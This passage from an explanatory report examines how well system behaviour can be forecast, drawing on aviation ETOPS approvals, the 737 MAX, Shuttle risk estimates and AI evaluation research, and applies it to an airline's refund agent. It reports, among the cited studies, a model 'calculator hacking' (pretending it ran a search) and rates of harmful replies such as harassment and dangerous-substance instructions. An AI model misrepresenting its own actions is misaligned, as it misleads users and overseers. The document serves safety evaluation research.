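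The waivers weaken the rule as a test of predictability. Unexplained shutdowns need no correction, although they are the ones engineers are least able to forecast. The waiver for a low rate also relies on the same small counts that made the corrections necessary, so five shutdowns in 250,000 hours would qualify even though the true rate might be twice the limit. The FAA partly makes up for this by ordering a correction whenever it judges a particular cause unsafe, whatever the rate.

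### Approval before service

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly its new 777 on ETOPS routes from the first day, when it would have no service record at all. The FAA agreed in 1994 to a method now known as early ETOPS. It replaces experience with evidence from several sources:

- The manufacturer reviews problems on its earlier aircraft and shows how the new design avoids each of them.
- It designs the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, aiming for the same rates that other combinations must achieve in service.
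- It runs an engine through 3,000 cycles, each representing a flight from take-off to landing, and three simulated diversions at high thrust. It then takes the engine apart. Boeing's data indicated that 95 per cent of significant new failure modes appear within 3,000 cycles.
- It flies at least one aircraft on long flights with diversions, some of them on one engine.
- It reports and corrects problems under a tracking system that continues after the aircraft enters service.

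The FAA reviewed the results in the Federal Register (2003). Each of the 777's three engine types went at least a year in service before its first shutdown. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018, 0.021 and 0.016, and one type exceeded the limit of 0.02 for a month. The engines also had leaks, cracked parts and other faults that could have caused more shutdowns in different circumstances. One shutdown happened because somebody had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line, which an analysis of the engine's design was unlikely to predict.

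Most of the early design faults had been visible before approval. When the engine makers took the test engines apart, they noted several worn or damaged parts but classed them as minor deviations. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions. In response, the FAA made this inspection compulsory and required manufacturers to analyse how each abnormal part might deteriorate in service.

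The FAA's view is that design and testing produce a design good enough for engineers to manage the remaining problems as they appear. It does not claim that they guarantee the reliability a service record would show. Under early ETOPS, engineers therefore learn about some problems only once the aircraft is carrying passengers, so the approach depends on fast reporting.

### The combined route

A manufacturer can also combine some service experience with most of the early ETOPS evidence. Under this method, the world fleet must complete 15,000 engine-hours in place of the programme of demonstration flights, but a shorter flight test is still necessary.

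| Route | Engine-hours in service | Main evidence in place of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000 | None, though the FAA may accept fewer hours if other factors compensate |
| Combined | 15,000 | Lessons from earlier aircraft, design analysis, the engine test and problem tracking |
| Early ETOPS | 0 | The same evidence, plus demonstration flights |

Fifteen thousand hours are almost useless for measuring the shutdown rate. Even if no engine shuts down, the upper bound on the rate is 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180 minutes.

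Boeing's 737 Next Generation showed that such a record can mislead. Boeing proposed to apply for 120-minute approval after 15,000 hours, and the fleet reached them in April 1998 without a shutdown. The first shutdown came on 9 May, after about 30,000 hours, and five more followed by the end of July. The rate peaked at 0.085, above the limit of 0.05. The clean start was not especially surprising, since a fleet with a true rate of 0.05 has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without a shutdown.

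The six shutdowns had three root causes. Airlines were adding aircraft so quickly that new shutdowns occurred before the manufacturers could correct known problems. Once the problems were corrected, the FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, with more than 300,000 engine-hours and a shutdown rate of 0.020. The FAA concluded that serious failures in testing may indicate that a design is not ready, but their absence does not assure that it is.

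### Reducing a permission

Regulators can also narrow permitted use. In April 2018 the FAA cut the ETOPS diversion-time limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 to 140 minutes, as AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported. These engines powered about a quarter of the 787 fleet.

The cause was that the failure of one engine made the failure of the other more likely. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) reports that certain compressor blades vibrated at high thrust under some conditions, and that the vibration could crack them. If one engine failed, the pilots would normally increase the thrust of the other, which might then have to run that way for hours. Squaring the shutdown rate, even an accurately measured one, would therefore have underestimated the risk of losing both engines.

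The FAA acted on several engine failures, inspections that found cracked blades, and the manufacturer's explanation of how the damage occurred. It did not wait for a double failure or for the shutdown rate to pass a limit. The order took effect the day it was published, without the usual public comment period.

### What a change does to the record: the Boeing 737 MAX

A service record applies to one combination of aircraft and engine, but manufacturers keep modifying both. When the 777's engine makers produced higher-thrust versions, the FAA accepted the original 3,000-cycle and flight tests as evidence for them because much of the hardware was similar. Boeing and the engine makers then ran smaller tests on whatever had changed. This saves a great deal of work but relies on someone correctly identifying everything a change affects.

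The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which reassessment after a change went wrong. The FAA approved it in March 2017 as a new version of the 737, which it had first approved in the 1960s. Under US rules, an assessment of a modified aircraft concentrates on the changes and the parts they affect, and most of the 737's design had been in service for decades.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could tilt the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The US Transportation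 Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about these changes.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time it detects a high angle, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it.

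The record of older 737s was still an accurate guide to how often angle-of-attack sensors failed, but not to what a failure could do on the MAX. A false reading could set off misleading warnings on the older aircraft, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to move the horizontal stabilizer and push the nose down. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted.

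The crash statistics came too late to help. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it. If it had matched the previous generation's record of roughly one fatal crash per 10 million flights, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights would have been about 1 in 800. Two crashes were therefore strong evidence that the old rate no longer applied. An analysis of what the software would do with a false reading could have exposed the problem before the first passenger flight.

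### Change plans for AI medical devices

Makers of medical devices that use AI may want to retrain their models every few months. Until recently, each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needed a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

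The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores that the new version must reach.
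- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

Suppose a program flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from two more makes of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still detects at least 90 per cent of strokes in scans that were not used to develop it. Using the program to look for tumours would be a different intended use and would require a new application.

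If the plan's test uses too few scans, a version that falls short of the standard can pass by luck. With 100 scans of strokes, a version whose true detection rate is 87 per cent has about a 23 per cent chance of scoring at least 90 per cent. With 1,000 scans, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. A manufacturer that tests several retrained versions and releases whichever one passes is more likely to get a lucky result, so the plan should limit the number of attempts and provide fresh scans for the final check.

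Small losses can also add up. If every update may be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates can make the product ten points worse without any of them breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the version that the FDA originally approved prevents this. Similarly, when competitors seek approval by showing that their product is equivalent to an existing one, the law requires them to compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

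These plans are stricter than the usual practice for software, because the manufacturer commits to the tests before seeing the results. They suit changes the manufacturer can describe in advance, but could hardly cover replacing the model with one whose weaknesses nobody has studied.

### Replacing an AI model

For an AI agent, that kind of replacement is routine. The airline in the previous section needed three million refund tasks without a serious error, or 300 days' work, to claim fewer than one serious error per million. If it changes the model every four months, each version completes only 1.2 million tasks. Even if a version made no serious errors, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 2.5 per million when the airline replaced it and had to start the count again.

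One response is to give evidence from earlier versions less weight, for example by counting each task that an earlier version completed as half a task. Statisticians use a similar method, the power prior, to combine old and new data. The accumulated record would support the airline's claim from a new version's first day only if it kept at least 71 per cent of its value at every replacement. The percentage to use has to come from evidence about how alike the versions are, not from a formula. Successive versions of a model can differ sharply, as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did when a prompt mentioned a benchmark.

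A discount also obscures the main danger, which is that a change may badly damage some behaviour while leaving most of it intact. If an update has a 1 per cent chance of making the agent fail on 1 task in 1,000, that possibility alone adds an average of ten errors per million tasks, ten times the airline's target.

Repeating part of the tests deals with this danger quickly. If the airline checks 10,000 tasks done by the new version, which is one day's work for the agent, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly show up. A smaller deterioration, to 1 error in 100,000 tasks, would probably escape notice. But if the chance of it is also 1 per cent, it adds only about 0.1 expected errors per million tasks. The airline can therefore keep relying on a strong earlier record after a modest test, if a harmful change is unlikely. If the chance of the smaller deterioration were 50 per cent,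 as it might be with an entirely new model, it would add about five expected errors per million tasks, and the airline would need a new record.

The right choice therefore depends on what has changed:

| Change | Treatment of the old record | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model on different servers | Carry it over | A sample of old tasks, to confirm that the results match |
| New wording in one instruction, or one new tool | Carry it over for tasks that the change cannot affect | Full tests of the affected tasks, and a random sample of the rest in case the list is wrong |
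| New or retrained model | Start again for the agent's failure rate | A new record of operation |
| New permissions or a new group of customers | Keep it for the old use only | A separate record for the new use |

Random sampling matters in the second row because the people who decide what a change affects can overlook something, as happened with the 737 MAX, and tests limited to the effects they listed would miss it too. A new tool can also make an old error more harmful. An agent that sometimes misreads a customer's name does little damage while it only answers questions, but may pay the wrong person once it can issue refunds.

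When the airline starts again, it can keep its test tasks, its list of known kinds of failure and the record of the conventional program that blocks large refunds, provided nobody has changed that program. It can also give the new model old tasks whose correct outcomes its staff have already established. A computer compares the results, and people examine only the differences. If the versions differ on 1 per cent of three million tasks, staff have to check 30,000. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, compared with 250,000 to check them all. This saves less time for long conversations, because a customer's next message depends on what the agent has just written, so someone has to simulate the customer's replies.

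The developer's history is also evidence, like the review of earlier aircraft in early ETOPS. If ten successive versions have each met a target, and an assessor knew nothing else beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next version an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. This estimate is useful for deciding whether a trial is worthwhile, but it is much too weak to support a claim about one error in a million. It also assumes that the next version resembles the earlier ones as much as they resembled one another.

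### Steps for a new version

The airline can use a new version long before it has three million clean tasks if it limits the damage each error can do. The table assumes 10,000 tasks a day and a serious error that costs the whole refund.

| Tasks without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Largest refund without approval by staff | Highest average loss per day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
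| 0 | None | £0 | £0 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £50 | £500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £500 | £500 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | £5,000 | £500 |

A new version would reach the last step after 30 days and could keep that permission for its remaining three months of use. The agent should prepare large refunds from the start, with staff approving them, so that its record includes the tasks it will later do alone. After a serious error, the airline should move the agent back a step until it has found the cause and tested a correction.

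Each step should require a minimum time, perhaps a week or a month, as well as a number of tasks, so that slow reports have time to arrive. Otherwise, a company that handles a million tasks a day would pass through all the steps in about seven hours, before customers had complained or anybody had investigated a failure. The 737 Next Generation had this problem when its fleet accumulated hours faster than engineers could correct faults.

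Software has one advantage over aircraft, because an operator can restore the previous version within minutes if the new one performs badly. This works only if the previous version is still available, so an airline that rents its model from a developer should find out how long the developer will keep old versions running and whether the developer can change a model without notice.

An operator who repeats only some of the tests after a change is predicting that the rest of the system's behaviour has stayed the same. The operator can write down that prediction before the release, with an expected failure rate for each kind of task, and compare it with what the new version does.

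## Testing whether behaviour can be forecast in advance

The most direct test of predictability is to write down a forecast of what a system will do, then score it against what the system does. Recording the forecast first guards against hindsight, because a pattern found after an event will fit that event whether or not it holds for the next one. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that successful results in AI typically come out of experiments and rarely confirm a prediction that researchers made beforehand.

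### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose an airline's AI agent is about to handle ten refund requests, five simple and five complicated. It has succeeded on half of its past requests. Three employees each forecast its chance of success. The agent then succeeds on four of the simple requests and one of the complicated ones.

| Forecaster | Forecast for each simple request | Forecast for each complicated request | Brier score |
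|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Carl | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The Brier score averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Ana favoured the correct outcome for eight of the ten requests, and each of these adds 0.2² = 0.04. The other two each add 0.8² = 0.64. Her score is therefore (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, the best of the three.

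Ana is perfectly calibrated on these requests, because 80 per cent succeeded where she said 80 and 20 per cent where she said 20. Ben is overconfident. Carl is also perfectly calibrated, but he only repeated the base rate, the agent's past frequency of success, which he could have done without reading the requests. A forecaster has to beat the base rate to show any understanding of when the agent fails. One measure is the skill score, the proportion by which a forecaster improves on the base rate's Brier score. Ana's is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 36 per cent.

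Ten requests are too few to rule out luck. If the agent had an even chance on every request, Ana would still score 0.16 or better about 5 per cent of the time. With 100 requests, she would score that well by luck less than once in a billion times.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. He pointed out that a 1 in 100,000 chance would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

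The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th.

| | If the risk was 1 in 100 | If the risk was 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 1.35 | 0.00135 |
| Chance of two or more losses | 39% | About 1 in 1.1 million |

Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the first Shuttle loss, so only the remaining 110 flights are a fair test of them. The chance of losing at least one more Shuttle on those flights was 67 per cent using the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 900 using the managers'. Both calculations leave the estimates unchanged, although NASA redesigned the faulty booster joints before flights resumed.

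The engineers' figure was also inexact. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk per flight from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The risk also changed as NASA corrected faults. Near the end of the programme, NASA reassessed it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones.

A base rate for rocket failures was available before the *Challenger* accident. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. The managers needed strong evidence to claim a risk a thousand times lower than 1 in 100. They had 24 flights without a loss, which by the 3/*n* rule supports only the claim that the risk was below about 1 in 8.

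The Brier score hardly distinguishes the two estimates. Over 135 flights it is 0.0146 for the engineers' figure and 0.0148 for the managers', because both gave the two losses a probability close to zero. A logarithmic score works better for rare events. Each forecast scores the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a loss adds 4.6 at 1 in 100 and 11.5 at 1 in 100,000. The totals for the 135 flights are 10.5 and 23.0, which means the actual record was about 260,000 times more probable under the engineers' figure.

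### How good the next model will be

People who say AI is predictable may mean they can forecast how good the next model will be, whether a given model will succeed at a given task, or how often it will do something rare. These forecasts need different evidence, and someone can be good at one and bad at the others.

Developers forecast the strength of future models by extending trends, such as the trend in pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is its average logarithmic score on text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use this loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

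In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line in February would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02 over the next nine months, but at the new rate it fell by about 0.12.

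Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of delayed research at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it. By contrast, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Forecasters could record both predictions now and score them in a year.

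The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. METR also measures the difficulty of tasks that models complete half the time, and found that this "time horizon" was doubling every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) concluded from the same data that growth had already passed its inflection point, after which an S-shaped curve flattens. If the doubling continued, the horizon would grow more than tenfold in two years, whereas on the simplest S-shaped curve, a quantity past its inflection point cannot double again. The acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures later in 2026 is evidence against an early slowdown, although loss and time horizon are different measures.

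Trends can also differ between measures. The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures of capability but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test, where a single straight line fitted the data best. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

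Even an accurate forecast of loss can miss large changes in what a model can do. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A forecast of general capability also doesn't help an airline decide which refund requests to give to the agent.

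### Whether a model will succeed at a given task

An August 2026 study by Prunty and colleagues describes AI systems by their capabilities and tasks by their demands. They explain this approach by comparison with the high jump. An athlete who has cleared 85 per cent of her jumps might succeed or fail at the next one, depending on the height of the bar. But if a coach knows that she can reliably clear two metres, the coach can predict that she will clear 1.8 metres and fail at three.

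The researchers listed 18 capabilities, such as working memory, planning and understanding other people, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each a task requires. Two language models then rated 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The models' ratings differed too much for two capabilities, so the researchers dropped these. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because many tended to appear in the same questions. Finally, they inferred each AI system's capabilities from the questions it got right and wrong.

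The inference relies on the margin between a system's capability and a task's demand. Leaving out a constant for overall difficulty, the probability of success on a task that needs one capability is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{capability} - \text{demand})}}$$

A system with a capability of 3 would succeed on 73 per cent of tasks with a demand of 2 and on 27 per cent of tasks with a demand of 4.

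Most tasks need several capabilities, so the researchers also had to decide whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a system has a margin of +2 in language and −1 in planning on a particular task. Averaging the margins gives a 62 per cent chance of success, while using only the lower one gives 27 per cent. The researchers used a rule that gives a result between these two, in this case 41 per cent.

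Nobody knows the true capabilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents whose capabilities they had set. The correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.84 across the eight capabilities and ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. When they used the estimates to judge which of two agents would suit a workplace activity better, they were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results depended on using the same difficulty constant for all the agents. When each agent had its own constant, the correlation for an agent's overall level fell from 0.98 to 0.12.

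The simulated agents answered according to the same formula the researchers used to analyse them, so the test shows that the method can recover an agent's capabilities if the formula is right. Prunty and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether real systems follow the formula.

They also profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. All were strong in factual knowledge and language and weak in keeping track of objects. The researchers combined these profiles with a survey of 410 workers, who rated which capabilities their work needs, to score each system's suitability for each activity. The score ranks systems but is not a probability of success, so nobody can check its calibration or calculate a Brier score for it. Researchers could test forecasts directly by setting aside some real tasks, recording a probability of success for each, running the systems and checking whether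 the forecasts were more accurate than predictions based on each system's average success rate. They could run the same test on an agent's stated confidence in its own answers.

### How often a model will do something rare

A company might test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to answer millions, so a harmful reply that never appeared in the test can easily appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such replies from small tests. Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that got a safe reply may still have, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one.

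The researchers estimate this probability for each test request and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. If *p* is the highest probability to expect among *n* requests, they assume that for large *n*

$$-\ln p = C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The negative logarithm of that chance falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and the formula reduces it by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in requests.

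| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful reply to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 |

Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that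 fits a bell curve to all the test results. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give a developer false confidence.

The method did better at forecasting what fraction of requests would have a high chance of producing a key word from the harmful instructions. On average, its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 2,000.

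In all these tests, the small and large sets of requests came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their requests, as people trying to misuse a model do, or compare their forecasts with the behaviour of a model in public use.

OpenAI researchers made that comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They used the company's replay method, in which a new model answers messages from past conversations. On 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, along with the rule for scoring them. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table gives four of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

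| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Their logarithmic scores beat this base rate's on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. At first the April forecasts seemed slightly better on average, though not significantly. The team then found that it had entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the base rate look like a worse predictor than it was.

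Many of the rates had barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a close forecast for them. The simulation came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Replaying conversations therefore seems most useful for detecting changes. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change, and so cannot use the simulation for those and the old rate for the rest.

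The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

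A replay is also too small to reveal very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could choose riskier conversations and then correct the estimate for that choice.

### What an observer cannot infer from behaviour

These methods assume that future use will resemble recorded use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how little an observer may be able to predict when it does not. The paper considers an AI system that always chooses the action with the best expected result according to its internal model of the world. That model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the setting where the observer has watched the system. The observer has unlimited data about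 the system's behaviour in that setting but cannot see the model.

The paper defines two degrees of predictability for a new setting:

- The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, whichever internal model the system has, provided that the model fits the observed behaviour.
- The system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action except one.

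Weak predictability is enough for safety if the observer can rule out all the dangerous actions.

One example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the observed setting, two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with A, and all of them recover with B. Among the other three in five, a third recover whichever treatment they receive. B is better overall, so the system chooses B.

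The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Three in five patients had unhealthy blood pressure before taking the drug, and nobody has observed how they would respond to treatment once it was corrected. B's overall recovery rate would be 40 per cent if none of them recovered and 100 per cent if all of them did. For A, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. A system whose internal model predicts 20 per cent for A and 80 for B would choose B, while one whose model predicts 80 per cent for A and 40 for B would choose A. Both models fit the record, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

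In this simple case, the observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the other treatment's worst possible result. Bellot and colleagues prove a general form of this condition. Whenever the condition fails, at least two internal models fit the same record and lead to different choices.

The condition is easier to meet if the new setting was already common in the record. Suppose nine in ten patients already had healthy blood pressure, and eight of those nine recovered with B and three with A. Under the second drug, B's recovery rate would be between 80 and 90 per cent and A's between 30 and 40. The observer could then predict that the system would choose B. The uncertainty is only as large as the share of cases unlike anything in the record, as with software used in unfamiliar conditions.

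The proof covers observers who see only behaviour. Nguyen points out that neural networks are software, fully specified by mathematics and code, so researchers can in principle analyse them directly. In practice, the networks are too complicated for theory to predict much. The limit that Bellot and colleagues describe would not apply to someone who could reliably read a system's internal model, and they regard their result as a reason to study such models.

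### When a statistical forecast is enough

An engineer could reply that few decisions require this much certainty. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can conclude no matter which internal model the system has, even a very unlikely one. A hospital may only need to know how often the system will choose the wrong treatment, and it can find that out by testing, without knowing anything about the internal model. It could give the system the records of 300 patients who take the second drug, while doctors continue to make the decisions. If the system chose B every time, the upper bound on how often it chooses A would be about 1 per cent.

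This reply is convincing when testers can get a representative sample of the new conditions and no single failure is disastrous. The hospital can sample patients who take a drug it already prescribes, but not patients who will take a drug that nobody has invented yet. Similarly, Williams and colleagues do not regard their own forecasts as evidence of what will happen if a model suddenly gains new abilities or tools.

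When one failure is disastrous, an accurate forecast of the failure rate may be a reason not to use the technology. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was a fairly good forecast of how often NASA would lose a Shuttle, but it did not show which flights would fail. A similar rate of small refund errors by the airline's agent could be acceptable, because the airline can set money aside for them and correct them later.

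## Checking whether new kinds of failure are still appearing

A failure rate can stay low and steady while new kinds of failure keep appearing. Suppose an airline uses two AI agents to process refunds, and each has failed 200 times in two million tasks, or about once in 10,000. The first agent's failures fall into ten kinds, all of which staff have seen many times. The second agent's fall into 150 kinds, 120 of which have occurred only once. The airline could write a rule to catch each of the first agent's ten kinds. It would need 150 rules for the second agent, and more than half of that agent's next failures would probably still get past them because they would be of new kinds.

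The second agent's failure rate may be as easy to forecast as the first's, because the total from many small, unrelated causes tends to vary little. The damage from its failures is harder to forecast. If a familiar kind of error has cost about £50 each time, the next one will probably cost about the same. But an error from a new cause might cost £100,000, and the record of past errors could not rule that out.

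### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing worked out how to estimate the chance of meeting something new while he was breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good, a statistician, published the method in 1953, and ecologists now use it to judge how many species they have missed. For failures, let *N* be the number on record and *n*₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Then

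$$P(\text{the next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If an airline has recorded 200 failures, and 12 kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

We can see why this works by writing each of the 200 failures on a card and shuffling the pack. The last card shows a kind of failure that is missing from the other 199 only if that kind appears once in the pack. Twelve cards meet this condition, so the chance is 12 in 200. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind should be about the same.

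With one failure a day, the airline should expect a new kind about every 17 days, but this estimate is rough. If eight other kinds have occurred exactly twice, a formula that the statistician Warren Esty published in 1983 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 11 per cent for the chance that the next failure is of a new kind.

The airline can use the estimate to forecast how many new kinds of failure will appear. At a constant 6 per cent, the next 50 failures would include three new kinds, but the airline should expect two or three because each discovery leaves fewer to find. If ten appear, the agent or its work has probably changed.

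### What the estimate assumes

The calculation depends on four conditions:

- The mix of failures stays the same. A new model, a new group of customers or an ageing part can bring in kinds that the old record could not contain.
- Failures occur independently. If one server fault causes 50 identical errors, staff should count them as one failure. Otherwise *N* grows and the estimate falls, although nobody has learned anything.
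- Staff notice every kind. A kind that always escapes notice never enters the record.
- Staff sort failures by a consistent rule. If they split "misread the amount" into a separate kind for each currency, the number of kinds seen once might rise from 12 to 40 and the estimate from 6 to 20 per cent.

Engineers have found the last condition hard to meet even for simple products. In *Failure*, a study of how engineers use the word, Del Frate (2014) found many competing definitions. In one investigation of car seat belts, experienced engineers said the push-buttons had failed although they still worked. Pan and colleagues say AI has no agreed definition of failure either, and they call for a standard classification. They sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's loop of planning and action, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. But a severe incident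 can involve all four, so two analysts could classify it differently. An operator should therefore set the sorting rule before counting failures, and reclassify old failures if the rule changes.

Repairs also distort the estimate. If engineers remove each fault after its first appearance, no kind ever occurs twice and the estimate is 100 per cent, even if failures have become very rare. The operator should then look at how many new kinds appear per million tasks. The airline had 200 failures in two million tasks, or 100 per million, so an estimate of 6 per cent means six new kinds per million. A system is becoming more predictable if that number falls while the amount and variety of use stay the same or grow.

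Published incident reports rarely include exposure, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes, not to calculate rates. The Good–Turing estimate needs no exposure figure, but published reports are still a poor basis for it. Journalists and companies are more likely to publicise novel incidents, so a collection of published incidents will contain too many kinds seen only once.

### The Comet

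The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while a committee looked for the cause. The committee considered several possibilities, including metal fatigue in the wings, and judged a fire most likely. Engineers made changes to protect against the suspected causes, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

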